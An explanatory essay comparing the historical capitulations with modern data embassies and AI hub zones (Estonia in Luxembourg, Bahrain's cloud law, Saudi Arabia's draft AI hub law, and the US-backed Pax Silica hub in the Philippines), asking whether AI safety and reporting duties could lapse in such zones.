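# Would special zones for AI data centres repeat the history of the capitulations?

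## What the capitulations were and the pattern they are said to show

The capitulations were grants and treaties that put foreign merchants in the Ottoman Empire under the law of their own consuls instead of local law. Sultans gave the early ones to Italian trading cities in the fifteenth century, and over the next four hundred years their successors extended them to most European states and several in the Americas. Qing China, Japan and Siam signed treaties with similar terms in the nineteenth century. The system ended in Turkey only in 1923, and later in Egypt and China. Historians and lawyers often tell the story as a warning, in which a ruler makes a small concession for sensible reasons and later rulers cannot take it back.

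Governments are now negotiating sites for AI data centres and factories where foreign law, or a special regime, would replace the host country's own. This raises the question of whether exemptions from AI safety and reporting rules would pile up and persist there as the old trading privileges did. The question became practical in May 2026, when Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026) reported that Washington had asked for American law and embassy-like status at an industrial hub planned for New Clark City, north of Manila, and that Philippine officials had refused. *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026) reported that the two governments had still not settled the hub's terms as of late November, and that Philippine trade officials were aiming for a framework by the end of the year.

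The Manila Bulletin editorial *High price of certainty in New Clark City* (2026) said that the American proposal "resembles an extraterritorial arrangement". Extraterritoriality exempts persons or places on a state's territory from its courts and laws, usually in favour of another state's. The host state owns the territory, and the home state is the foreign state whose nationals, companies or data are exempt. A capitulation is one way to create such an exemption. It was a grant or treaty, first made by the Ottoman Empire, that gave foreigners from a named state trading rights and freedom from much local law. Foreign consuls heard the cases of their own states' nationals in consular courts.

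### A sultan's grant

The word "capitulations" comes from the Latin *capitula*, the small headings that divided the text, and has nothing to do with surrender. The Ottomans called the document an *ahdname*, roughly a letter of pledge. Sir Edwin Pears complained in 1905 that people in England, including the House of Commons, had the wildest ideas about what the capitulations were. British residents of Constantinople reprinted his complaint in a 1922–23 pamphlet, *The Capitulations*.

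A non-Muslim foreigner could travel in the Ottoman Empire under an *aman*, a safe-conduct, but only for one lunar year. After that he had to leave or become a subject of the sultan and pay the poll tax on non-Muslims. *Intra-European Litigation in Eighteenth-Century Izmir* (Vanneste, 2022) explains that the capitulations freed merchants of a friendly state from the poll tax, so they could stay indefinitely without becoming Ottoman subjects. The capitulations also fixed customs duties. The English paid 5% under their grant of 1580 and 3% from 1601; the Dutch got the 3% rate in 1612 and the French in 1673. In return the sultan expected peace and friendship. According to *Turkish Capitulations Begin* (Langenheim, 2022), he could retract the grant whenever he felt that the other side had broken its pledge.

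The Dutch text of 1612 has fifty-nine articles, and the fifth contains the legal privilege. If lawsuits or even killings occurred among the Dutch, their ambassador and consul were to decide the case by Dutch custom, and "no qadis [Ottoman district judges] or legal officers should interfere". The sultans were offering terms that merchants already knew from Christian ports. A Byzantine emperor had allowed the Venetians their own judges in 1082, and by 1450 ten of the fourteen foreign trading communities in Bruges had consular jurisdiction.

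Accounts differ on when the capitulations began. Many, including Langenheim's, start with a treaty of 1535 or 1536 between Süleyman the Magnificent and Francis I of France. Vanneste reports more recent research suggesting that this document never had legal force, and dates the first French capitulations for the whole empire to 1569. Following the historian Alexander de Groot, Vanneste treats a Venetian grant of 1482 as the first true capitulation. Langenheim presents the 1536 text as a binding treaty between two sovereigns, but if it never took effect, the French privilege, like the Venetian one, began as a grant the sultan could revoke.

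### What stayed with the Ottoman courts

The exemption was never total. A dispute between a European and an Ottoman subject went to the qadi, who could not hear it unless the consulate's interpreter, the dragoman, was present. Lawsuits against consuls or dragomans, and foreigners' cases worth more than 4,000 aspers (silver coins), went to the Imperial Council in Istanbul, the empire's highest court. Ottoman officials also kept some police powers. As late as 1740, they could search a privileged foreigner's house for fugitives or smuggled goods, according to the encyclopedia article *Capitulations, Middle East*.

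For a long time the grants contained no rule for disputes between Europeans of different nations, such as a Dutchman and a Frenchman, because each grant concerned one nation only. The consuls themselves adopted the Roman law principle that the plaintiff sues in the defendant's court. The Ottoman government first acknowledged this practice in the French capitulations of 1740. Europeans could also take a case to an Ottoman judge, though their consuls discouraged it for fear of setting a precedent.

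Practice did not always match the texts. Cornelis Pauw, the Dutch consul in Aleppo, wrote home in 1615 that Ottoman traders commonly brought their disputes to European consuls, partly because the qadi was expensive and partly because the Europeans threatened to boycott anyone who refused. He complained that his own countrymen exploited this by pressing him to rule for them even when they were in the wrong, and that some threatened to go to the Ottoman court if he would not. So from early on, the boundary between consular and Ottoman jurisdiction shifted in both directions with bargaining power. Van den Boogert (2020), in *The Capitulations and the Ottoman Legal System*, disputes the idea that Europeans were simply immune to Ottoman justice, an idea that comes largely from Western sources of the period.

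### The Chinese version and its neighbours

Unlike the Ottoman regime, China's began with a military defeat. After losing the First Opium War to Britain, the Qing government signed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, which opened five ports to British trade. Supplementary agreements in 1843 gave British consuls the power to try British subjects for crimes committed in China. The United States and France obtained their own treaties the following year. In *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire*, Slys (2014) describes consular jurisdiction in China as an invention of nineteenth-century imperialism, whereas the Ottoman kind grew slowly out of older grants. A sixteenth-century sultan could decline to renew a predecessor's promise, but the Qing emperor's treaty bound his successors from the start. Japan and Siam had not lost a war when they signed their treaties, but they had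 seen what happened to China.

| Host state | Start | Instrument | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire | 1482 (Venice), 1569 (France) | Sultan's grants, later treaties | 1923, Treaty of Lausanne |
| Egypt | 1517, after the Ottoman conquest | Separate grants to Venice and France, later the general Ottoman capitulations | 1937, Montreux Convention, with a transition to 1949 |
| China | 1842–43 | Treaty of Nanjing and its supplements | 1943 for Britain and the United States |
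| Siam | 1855 | Bowring Treaty with Britain | 1937–38, new treaties |
| Japan | 1858 | Commercial treaties with the United States and four European powers | 1899, under treaties signed from 1894 |

The end dates are simplified, because home states gave up their rights at different times. They also leave out one failed attempt to end the system. The Ottoman government declared the capitulations void from 1 October 1914, but the powers refused to accept this.

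### Five claims

Slys sums up the Ottoman history with the adage about giving an inch and losing a mile. Öktem and Demirkol (2026), in *Investor's Quest for Judicial Security*, offer a lawyer's version, in which promises of equal treatment gradually weakened the empire's jurisdiction over foreigners while individuals shopped around for the most useful foreign protection. Summaries like these run several assertions together. Pulled apart, there are five:

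1. The host began with a limited grant, made for its own reasons.
2. Other powers then obtained the same privilege.
3. The privilege came to cover people and subjects outside the original grant.
4. The host lost the power to withdraw it.
5. The host got out late, and at a high cost.

Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A host might sign a contract with one company that would be ruinous to break, but never extend its terms to anyone else. Or it might give the same tax break to twenty countries and let it lapse after five years. Anyone who uses the capitulations to predict the future of AI zones has to argue for each claim separately.

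There is good evidence that the Ottoman Empire first made these grants out of self-interest. When war with Persia resumed in 1578, the sultan's government needed tin, lead and steel for its guns, and the pope had forbidden Christians to sell munitions to the Ottomans. The English were willing to ignore the ban, and in 1580 the sultan granted them capitulations. The same claim fits China poorly, because China made its grants after losing a war to Britain.

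The spread from one power to another is the easiest of the five to document. The United States had a treaty by 1830, Brazil by 1858 and Mexico by 1864. Much of this spread came through the most-favoured-nation clause, a treaty promise that one party will receive any better treatment the other gives to a third state.

The privileges spread to new people and matters in several ways. European consuls sold protection to non-Muslim Ottoman subjects, who became protégés, locals with a foreigner's privileges. Ottoman officials could still search foreigners' homes in 1740, but by the early twentieth century a policeman needed permission from a consulate or embassy to enter one. On this point, the Ottoman record strongly supports the claim, although Pauw's letter shows that some of the blurring began within three years of the first Dutch grant and did not require centuries of decline.

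The loss of the power to withdraw is harder to establish, because the two sides never agreed on what the capitulations were. Early grants needed confirmation from each new sultan. The French capitulations of 1740 dropped that requirement and became permanent. Ak (2026), in *Amerikan Diplomasi Belgelerine Göre Osmanlı Devleti’nin Kapitülasyonları Kaldırması*, shows from American diplomatic papers that the Ottoman government still regarded the privileges as concessions the sultan could revoke. When it abrogated them in 1914, the United States replied that a unilateral act could not affect the rights of American citizens (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador*, 1914). *The Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations* (1914), an editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, explained that the United States usually gave up such privileges only after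 the host had reformed its laws and the United States was satisfied with the reforms.

Yet the Ottoman government governed without the capitulations throughout the First World War. By 1914 it could still withdraw them, but it had lost the ability to do so with other states' acceptance. This claim is weaker than the usual one, but probably the right one to apply to modern agreements, because a sovereign can nearly always break them if it is willing to bear the consequences.

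The table partly supports the claim that exit was late and costly. The Ottoman regime lasted more than four centuries and the Chinese one about a hundred years, but Japan got out in four decades. "Costly" could refer either to what it took to leave or to the damage done by staying. *Capitulations, Middle East* notes that scholars still disagree about the damage, specifically whether the Ottoman Empire could have kept pace with western Europe if it had never granted the privileges.

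### Foreign law or no law

A merchant whom the sultan exempted from Ottoman law was still subject to other law. In 1614 the States General, the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic, authorised Pauw to judge all civil and criminal matters that came before him, with local Dutch merchants as his assistant judges. A Dutch trader in Aleppo who cheated a Dutch partner could therefore be tried. The law that court applied was loose by modern standards, since the Republic had no single national code. In the commercial cases from Izmir that Vanneste studied, the consul relied mainly on the "merchants' style", customs that traders of many nations recognised. It was still law, and it was enforced. Replacement law is the foreign law that applies where the host has set aside its own. If there is no replacement law, or nobody enforces it, the exemption leaves a gap.

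With AI rules, it is easy to miss whether a zone replaces the host state's law or only removes it, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose a host state requires operators of AI systems to report serious accidents to a regulator. A zone agreement could remove that rule and apply a home-state rule with the same content, enforced by officials who can inspect the site. The operator would then report to a different office. But if the home state has no such rule, or its rule stops at its own borders, or it has no inspectors within reach, the operator reports to nobody. Such a gap alone is enough to make the zone a regulatory haven, a place that attracts business by offering lighter rules than the places where the effects are felt. Replacing the host's law creates a haven only if the particular foreign rules are weaker than the host's.

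Which laws would apply under the request at New Clark City depends on how its wording is read. Manila Bulletin described a site that would operate under "US common law". Strictly, common law is the law that judges build up case by case, such as the rules on contracts and negligence, rather than statutes passed by legislatures. In that sense, the phrase would let an investor sue over a broken contract inside the zone but would not bring in any statutory duty to report an AI accident. If the phrase means American law in general, it could bring in that duty too, provided the American statute applied in the zone and someone was there to enforce it.

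## Data centres placed under another country's law

Several governments have drafted or signed terms that set aside the host country's law inside a data centre, and these terms are more precise than anything yet public about New Clark City. Such a site is usually called a data embassy, which means a data centre, or part of one, whose contents are protected from the host state's jurisdiction in favour of another state's. The arrangements range from a host promising little more than to stay out of a server room to a Saudi proposal, still only a draft, under which a foreign state's laws would apply to everything inside.

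### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

In 2007 cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, and the government later decided to keep a copy of its critical data abroad. It tried a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014, but Euronews (2019) reported that the trial did not give it the control it wanted. In June 2017 Estonia instead signed a treaty with Luxembourg to host the data there. By 2019 it was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year for the hosting.

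The Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), the bill that put the deal before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the treaty and Luxembourg's official commentary on it. Article 3 makes the premises inviolable. Luxembourg's police, courts and other officials may not search them or seize anything there, and may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. Article 5 makes Estonia's equipment immune from every form of legal process, and Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize either.

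Luxembourg kept some legal authority over the Estonian data centre. According to its commentary on the treaty, the data centre is not legally an embassy, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it, and no individual gets immunity. Luxembourg could therefore prosecute a technician who stole a disk, although its police would need Estonia's permission to search for evidence among the servers. No article of the treaty replaces Luxembourg's law with Estonia's. Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that conflicts with the treaty's purpose, which is to host Estonian state data, so Estonia could not easily rent the space to a private AI developer.

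Estonia or Luxembourg can end the treaty with 24 months' notice, whereas the French capitulations of 1740 were permanent. When the treaty ends, Luxembourg must return the data and equipment to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it protects its own archives until a legal representative appears. This clause seems to have been written in case Estonia is occupied.

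Monaco followed Estonia in opening an "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, also with guarantees of immunity, according to *E-embassies in Luxembourg* on the government website luxembourg.public.lu. Monaco has its own agreement, and the Estonian treaty contains no most-favoured-nation clause, so Estonia could not have used its treaty to claim any better terms Monaco might have won.

### Why an embassy is not foreign soil

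Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told the press in 2019 that under the deal "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty supports neither claim. Many people hold the same mistaken belief about ordinary embassies.

In *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*, Yeong, who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, describes the protections the Vienna Convention gives a foreign mission. Article 22 bars the host's officials from entering without the mission's consent and obliges the host to protect the building. Articles 29 and 31 shield diplomats from arrest and criminal prosecution, and Article 27 protects official communications. Apart from such privileges, the host's law applies inside the mission. Yeong concludes that people misunderstand embassies if they expect data in a data embassy to fall automatically under the sending state's law.

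Inviolability limits enforcement of the host country's law, but the law still applies. If Luxembourg required operators of AI systems to report serious accidents, the Estonian treaty would not cancel that duty inside the data centre, but an inspector could not walk in to check. The capitulations did almost the opposite, replacing the law that applied to a merchant but leaving Ottoman officials some power to search the merchant's house.

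### Bahrain's law for cloud customers

Bahrain passed a single law that can cover many foreign states. The English text, the Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018), places a foreign customer's content under the laws of the customer's home state and the exclusive jurisdiction of that state's courts and authorities. The customer may be a government or a private company. Bahrain's Council of Ministers designates the foreign states and data centres that qualify, after which customers do not need a treaty.

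Suppose Bahrain has designated Switzerland, and a Swiss bank keeps records in a qualifying data centre in Manama. A Swiss court could order the cloud provider to preserve those records or hand them over. The provider would have to send a copy of the order to Bahrain's Attorney General. Once the order was final, Bahraini officials would have to enforce it if the Swiss court asked for help.

The decree defines customer content broadly, to include software, data, images and any "computational results" the customer gets from the service. A company that trained an AI model in Bahrain could plausibly argue that the finished model counts as customer content, along with the training data. The definition does not cover the building, the provider's staff or the provider's own conduct, so Bahrain can still apply its rules on matters such as fire safety and employment.

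Yeong sees a serious gap in this design. After a break-in at the data centre, the customer could sue the provider for breach of contract, but that would not replace a public investigation. Bahrain would have set aside its own public law on the data. The foreign regulator might not know that its law applied there, might never have agreed to enforce it, or might have no practical way to collect evidence from abroad, whereas the Dutch consul in Aleppo lived in the city.

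The decree ties the applicable law to the state where the customer is domiciled, constituted or established. This is more restrictive than Yeong's description of it as letting cloud providers choose which law applies. A company can still choose where to set up a subsidiary, which is one way that new users gain privileges of this kind.

As a remedy, Yeong proposes "data corridors" between special economic zones, which are areas where a state applies different tax, customs or business rules under its own law. Yeong's example is the zone shared by Singapore and the Malaysian state of Johor. The two states would align their data protection and cybersecurity rules with an international standard, and data centres and their customers would choose between those states' laws. The regulators would agree in advance to help each other gather evidence. This arrangement would put someone in charge of investigating,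 which the Bahraini decree does not guarantee.

Bahrain can withdraw the privilege without anyone else's agreement. Its Council of Ministers may remove a state or a data centre from the list by regulation, and the old rules then continue for 120 days.

### Saudi Arabia's draft, article by article

The Saudi communications regulator, CST, invited comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025, presenting it as a way to attract investment in data centres and AI. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* points out that the draft uses "AI" only in its title and refers elsewhere to "advanced technologies". Under the draft, a hub is a data centre or a clearly separated part of one. The draft calls the home state a "guest country".

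Articles 3 and 4 create private hubs, which a foreign government would run for its own use under its own laws. The government would first need a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. That agreement would set the immunities for the hub's staff, premises, communications, data and technology, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. The immunity for staff goes beyond anything in the Estonian treaty. O'Connell, a technology lawyer in the Kingdom, writes in *KSA* that Saudi officials could still enter a hub in a fire or a national emergency.

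Articles 5 and 6 let a private operator run an extended hub, again under the guest country's law. Reed Smith, an international law firm, says two agreements would be needed, one between Saudi Arabia and the guest country and one between Saudi Arabia and the operator. The guest country would have to guarantee that the operator obeyed the relevant laws. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) adds that the rules for private hubs would also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agreed otherwise, though CMS finds the wording on privileges unclear. Outside the hub, the operator would remain under Saudi law unless it had a specific exemption. This arrangement comes closest to the position of a Dutch merchant in Aleppo, because a private business would work on the host's territory under foreign law, with a foreign government responsible for it.

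The virtual hubs in Articles 7 and 8 resemble the Bahraini scheme. A Saudi-incorporated provider would need official approval, but the customer's home state would not need a treaty with Saudi Arabia. That state's laws would govern the customer's content, and its courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over it. The draft also provides for the foreign authorities to oversee and investigate the content. On paper this answers Yeong's objection to the Bahraini law, but a Saudi statute cannot make foreign regulators carry out that oversight.

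Saudi Arabia could still intervene in a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the hub's content might harm the Kingdom or any other state. This power would presumably cover an AI system used to attack a third country's power grid, but probably not one that was merely untested or badly documented.

Under Article 10, a new authority would keep a register of hubs, monitor them and oversee the agreements. It could refuse approval to a guest country, an operator or a provider. Article 9 allows the Council of Ministers to end any agreement or approval to protect Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations lapse. In 1914 the powers denied that the Ottoman government could abrogate the capitulations on its own. A guest country in Saudi Arabia, by contrast, would have signed up under a law that already gave the government such a right.

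Law firms disagree about how long a hub's privileges would last after termination. Pinsent Masons describes a period of 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allows it, for moving data and services out of any hub. Al Tamimi & Company applies the 120 days only to virtual hubs and leaves the period for private and extended hubs to the bilateral agreement. Reed Smith also describes a period that varies by type of hub. If Al Tamimi & Company is right, a guest country with enough leverage could negotiate a period of many years for a private or extended hub.

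The law would take effect 60 days after its publication in the official gazette. It appears not to have been published there by late 2026. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub*, lists no revised text or enactment after the consultation closed, and Nighat (2026), in *Data embassies*, still called the law a draft in late August.

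### A common framework, and the charge of "sovereignty washing"

Only a few states have formal data embassies so far. *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, July 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have data embassy agreements by 2029. Some officials want common terms before that happens. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* describes a World Economic Forum session at which Malaysia's digital minister and a Swiss state secretary discussed a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies".

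The result was a set of recommendations rather than a treaty. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (May 2026), written with the consultants Bain & Company, presents digital embassies as a way for countries short of land, energy or capital to use computing power abroad under their own law. Estonia's digital embassy was originally meant to keep government services running if the country's own systems failed. The Forum's version would also cover the computing needed to run AI.

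The framework gives advice on political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. Agreements should define any request by the host to see data and require it to be logged, and the guest country should be able to move its work elsewhere without being tied to one supplier. A joint commission could review audits and monitoring data. The paper also recommends independent audits and "appropriate AI safety evaluations", with published summaries, but it does not name a regulator that would receive accident reports or have the power to shut a system down.

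The paper warns that incomplete laws can leave loopholes for others to exploit, and that weak monitoring "can defeat strong paper protections". It also advises governments to build enough support for their decisions to "outlast political cycles". This is sensible for a country storing its land registry abroad, but a later government in the host state that wanted stricter AI rules might find the same durability unwelcome.

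Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, thinks data embassies risk becoming "sovereignty washing", in which governments have control in law but not in practice. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia for technical help, and Saudi Arabia's plans rest on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat argues that a data embassy depends on the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the machines, and fails if any one of these fails. Drone strikes on Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026 had just shown how exposed such sites could be.

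The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa makes the opposing case, though not in direct answer to Nighat. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Rachovitsa argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its own territory if it combines international law and technology with care, and uses Estonia as the main example. The Estonian treaty partly supports this, since Estonia owns the equipment and Luxembourg must keep out. But the treaty does not bind software suppliers, so it cannot make them keep supplying. To address that problem, the World Economic Forum proposes encryption without keys held by intermediaries and a tested plan for leaving. Nighat's charge seems stronger against a commercial hub that rents out American cloud services than against a small government archive.

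Nighat worries that the home state will get less control than it was promised, whereas in the Ottoman case the host lost control. Both could happen with an AI hub, because the host would have set aside its own law, and the home state, whose law applied instead, would depend on a private company to tell it what the machines were doing.

### What each arrangement takes away

The middle columns of the table show whether each arrangement exempts that item from the host's law. The Saudi entries describe the 2025 draft.

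| Form | Data | Premises | Staff | Computing activity | Replacement law | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg (Monaco's agreement is similar) | From search and seizure only | From entry, search and seizure only | No | No, but officials cannot enter to check | None | Estonia's: 24 months' notice by either state |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Yes | No | No | Results only | Law of the customer's home state | Bahrain removes the state or data centre from its list; 120 days' run-on |
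| Saudi private hub | Yes | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, as the bilateral agreement provides | Yes | Guest country's law | Saudi Council of Ministers ends it; run-on probably set by the bilateral agreement |
| Saudi extended hub | Yes | Probably, as for private hubs | Unclear | Yes | Guest country's law | As for private hubs |
| Saudi virtual hub | Yes | No | No | Processing of customer content, unless harmful to a state | Law of the customer's home state | Saudi Council of Ministers ends it; 120 days' run-on |

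None of these arrangements expressly exempts a facility from AI safety or reporting duties. Under the Estonian treaty, any such duty in Luxembourg's law still applies but is harder to enforce. Bahrain's decree could displace a Bahraini rule about a customer's model or its outputs, but probably not one imposed on the company running the data centre. Saudi private and extended hubs would go furthest. Because the guest country's law would apply there in general, any Saudi rule on AI testing or accident reports could stop applying along with other Saudi rules, without anyone having argued that AI developers deserved an exemption.

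The foreign law could also be stricter than the local law it replaced. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, suggested that a Saudi hub could allow the European Union's AI Act to apply there. The Act would have to cover a data centre in Saudi Arabia, and AI laws differ in how far they apply to systems abroad. A European authority would also have to be able to inspect the site.

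## The American-backed AI zones in the Philippines, Israel and the Emirates

Saudi Arabia put its draft law out for public comment, but the terms of the American-backed hub at New Clark City in the Philippines are harder to establish. The Philippines and the United States have signed only a preliminary agreement, and their officials have described it differently. A similar plan in Israel would keep Israeli sovereignty but let Americans run the site day to day. The third project, in Abu Dhabi, consists of data centres, and the governments behind it announced no exemption from Emirati law.

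### A coalition with few obligations

All three host states belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States launched in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Its declaration covers minerals, energy, chips and the most advanced AI models. The coalition started with seven members. The Philippines joined in April 2026 as the thirteenth, and by October there were 26, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026).

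Joining Pax Silica commits a country to very little. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* points out that the declaration is two pages long, non-binding and has no means of enforcement. Ceferino Rodolfo, the trade undersecretary who signed for the Philippines, said that every member signs the same template. Joining therefore did not exempt anyone from Philippine law.

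In Pax Silica, which has grown from seven members to 26, one foreign state is signing up many possible hosts. This growth looks a little like the spread of the capitulations, though in that case a single host, the Ottoman Empire, granted privileges to many foreign states. Smith argues that the coalition is already a form of AI governance, because investment rules and industrial deals shape who can build AI long before a regulator examines a model.

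### What the two governments signed in April

The Philippines, the host country, made the first written offer of land. On 9 April 2026 the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state agency that redevelops former military camps, sent a proposal to Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. Daily Tribune (2026) reported that the proposal offered 4,000 acres (about 1,600 hectares) for a "Pax Silica Coordination Office". The office would coordinate mineral supplies, plan industry and infrastructure jointly, attract private capital, support training and do anything else the two governments agreed on.

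They signed an agreement on 16 April. The United States calls the site an economic security zone. BCDA called it a "Golden Node" and quoted Helberg, who described it as "anchored in the rule of law" without specifying whose law he meant.

According to the extract in Slashdot's *US To Create High-Tech Manufacturing Zone In Philippines*, the Wall Street Journal, which had interviewed Helberg, reported the next day that the hub would operate under US common law and have diplomatic immunity like an American embassy's, the first such arrangement in the world. It also reported that Manila had given the United States the site rent-free on a two-year lease "renewable for 99 years".

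On 24 April Philippine officials showed reporters the signed agreement, and the government's Board of Investments posted it online. *Philippine-US 'economic security zone' eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (Manila Bulletin, 2026) differs from the Journal's account on several points. BCDA keeps the land, and the United States becomes the master lessee, or main tenant, and is responsible for roads, power and other infrastructure. The first two years are free, as an "unconditional in-kind contribution" from the Philippines, and a later agreement will set the rent from the third year. Renewal needs the written consent of both sides, so the United States could not extend the lease to 99 years by itself.

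A lease of that length is still possible. Philippine law has allowed foreign investors to lease land for up to 99 years since 2025, and The Next Web (2026) reported in June that such a term was under discussion, along with about $10 billion of initial investment.

Rodolfo and Joshua Bingcang, BCDA's president, stressed that the Philippines did not give up sovereignty over the land in the agreement. That answers the charge that the country had given away territory, but it does not settle which law applies there. Under the capitulations, the sultan remained sovereign in Aleppo even though a Dutch consul tried Dutch merchants there.

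As the tenant, the American government could also claim immunity if BCDA sued over unpaid rent, which a company could not do. States have some immunity in each other's courts, although many countries, including the Philippines, deny it for purely commercial dealings. The United States could therefore argue that the hub served a governmental purpose. The public functions that BCDA itself listed for the "Coordination Office" would help that argument, even if the final framework never mentioned immunity.

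### The request and the refusal

Helberg visited the site on 18 May with representatives of more than a dozen American companies. When reporters asked Bingcang about the Journal's account, he replied, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that," as the Star reported in *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*. His reply is the best public evidence that the American side did ask for American law and immunity, and that the Journal had reported as settled something the Philippines had turned down.

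Helberg kept the idea open that day, indicating to Manila Bulletin that treating the hub as diplomatic property was one of the protections up for negotiation. Asked whether Washington would keep pressing for it, he said he was "not going to get ahead of those conversations". He said companies making long-term investments needed protection that would survive a change of government in either country. BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub* quotes him as saying that the April agreement gave the two sides two years to negotiate terms.

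Munoz, a Philippine Army officer, writes in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the economic anchor of the US-Philippine alliance* that Helberg later objected that the reports had taken him out of context. He may be right insofar as the Journal presented a proposal as a settled agreement, but Bingcang confirmed that the Americans had made the request. Munoz also lists the American zone as "agreed to operate without extraterritoriality and diplomatic immunity". That seems too strong, because Bingcang's refusal establishes the Philippine position, but Helberg's answers on 18 May fell short of accepting it.

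Philippine officials have named three statutes as the legal basis for the hub, though not always the same ones:

- The Special Economic Zone Act of 1995 covers investment incentives and operations in the country's economic zones.
- The Bases Conversion and Development Act of 1992 gives BCDA its powers over former military land.
- The Investors' Lease Act of 1993 governs how long foreign investors may lease land.

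The April documents rely on the first two laws, and The Star reports that Bingcang named the same two. Manila Bulletin and BusinessWorld instead report that he named the lease law and BCDA's own law. Which laws apply could affect tax breaks and which agency supervises the tenants, but officials have not presented any of these laws as a way to bring in American jurisdiction.

Manila Bulletin paraphrased Bingcang as saying that the hub would be subject only to the two laws he named. Read literally, that would exclude most Philippine regulation. He almost certainly did not mean this, since Rodolfo said during the same visit that the environment department would have its usual role and that the project would comply with labour law. On the officials' account, a general Philippine law on AI would apply in the hub as elsewhere, unless the framework excluded it.

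### A draft nobody outside can read

In April Bingcang expected a formal lease within six months. In mid-July he told ANC, a Philippine news channel, that the two sides were "exchanging the draft arrangement" and would finish it in two or three months. The State Department hoped to sign in November, when President Trump was due in Manila for a regional summit, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL, US finalize draft for Pax Silica AI hub framework* (2026). Finance Secretary Frederick Go hoped only for a signature by the end of the year, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines eyes Pax Silica framework deal with US within this year* (2026).

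Opposition grew over the summer. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defended the hub in his annual national address on 27 July. Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, quoted his promise of "quality jobs" alongside critics' warnings about sovereignty, farmland and the environment. The Senate held a hearing in August. On 26 August the presidential palace promised that Pax Silica agreements would not disadvantage the country (Guay, 2026, *Palace vows Pax Silica deals will protect Philippine interests*). On 31 August opponents launched a national network against the project.

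Helberg added to the suspicion by saying on a podcast that the first phase of the plan included the State Department "taking into custody" the zone. Bingcang denied that this would happen. *Make Pax Silica deal public* (Rosete, 2026) reports that the left-wing alliance Bayan demanded that the government publish the draft, including any provisions on territorial control, jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions, taxation and security.

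Regulatory exemptions may be the easiest item on Bayan's list to overlook. Philippine officials have firmly rejected foreign law and diplomatic immunity, but a framework entirely under Philippine law could still exempt tenants from particular Philippine rules, as special economic zones commonly do with taxes and customs. An exemption from AI reporting could be written the same way, and Bingcang's refusal on 18 May would not rule it out.

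Trump visited in November, but there was no signing. "There'll be no signing," the American ambassador, Lee Lipton, told reporters, and Marcos said the subject had not been on the agenda. About 6,000 people joined demonstrations in Manila and police detained at least 245, according to Human Rights Watch figures cited in *Marcos* (Docot, 2026). Protesters feared that the hub would displace farmers and indigenous Aeta communities and strain the water supply. During the visit, the White House announced a separate cloud partnership that included a plan to modernise the Philippine defence cloud, but the partnership did not settle who would govern New Clark City.

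On 20 November Marcos told reporters in Shenzhen that the two sides had not yet discussed terms or signed anything (Sarabia, 2026, *Marcos defends Pax Silica amid protests, clarifies no deal signed with US*). This is hard to reconcile with Bingcang's account in July that the two sides were exchanging drafts. Marcos may have meant that the governments had not agreed on anything binding beyond April's preliminary deal. If Bingcang was right, the government has a draft it could publish.

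As of late November it had not done so. The talks could continue past the year-end target, since the two-year window runs until April 2028. Marcos's term ends two months after that, so a long delay would leave the next president with terms agreed shortly before Marcos left office.

The table separates the American requests and press reports from what the April agreement contains and what Philippine officials have said about it.

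| Point | Requested or reported | April agreement | Philippine officials' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and immunity | Requested: US common law and embassy-like immunity | Nothing that gives up sovereignty, officials say | Request refused; Philippine law applies |
| Land | Reported: given to the United States | BCDA owns it; the United States is main tenant | BCDA must approve the master plan and can penalise breaches |
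| Lease | Reported: two years, renewable for 99 | Renewal only if both sides consent in writing | Up to 99 years under discussion |
| Rent | Reported: none | None for two years, then a rate still to be agreed | Same as the agreement |
| Control | Helberg: "taking into custody" | The United States develops the infrastructure | Custody denied; an ordinary business contract |

### Treaty port or industrial estate

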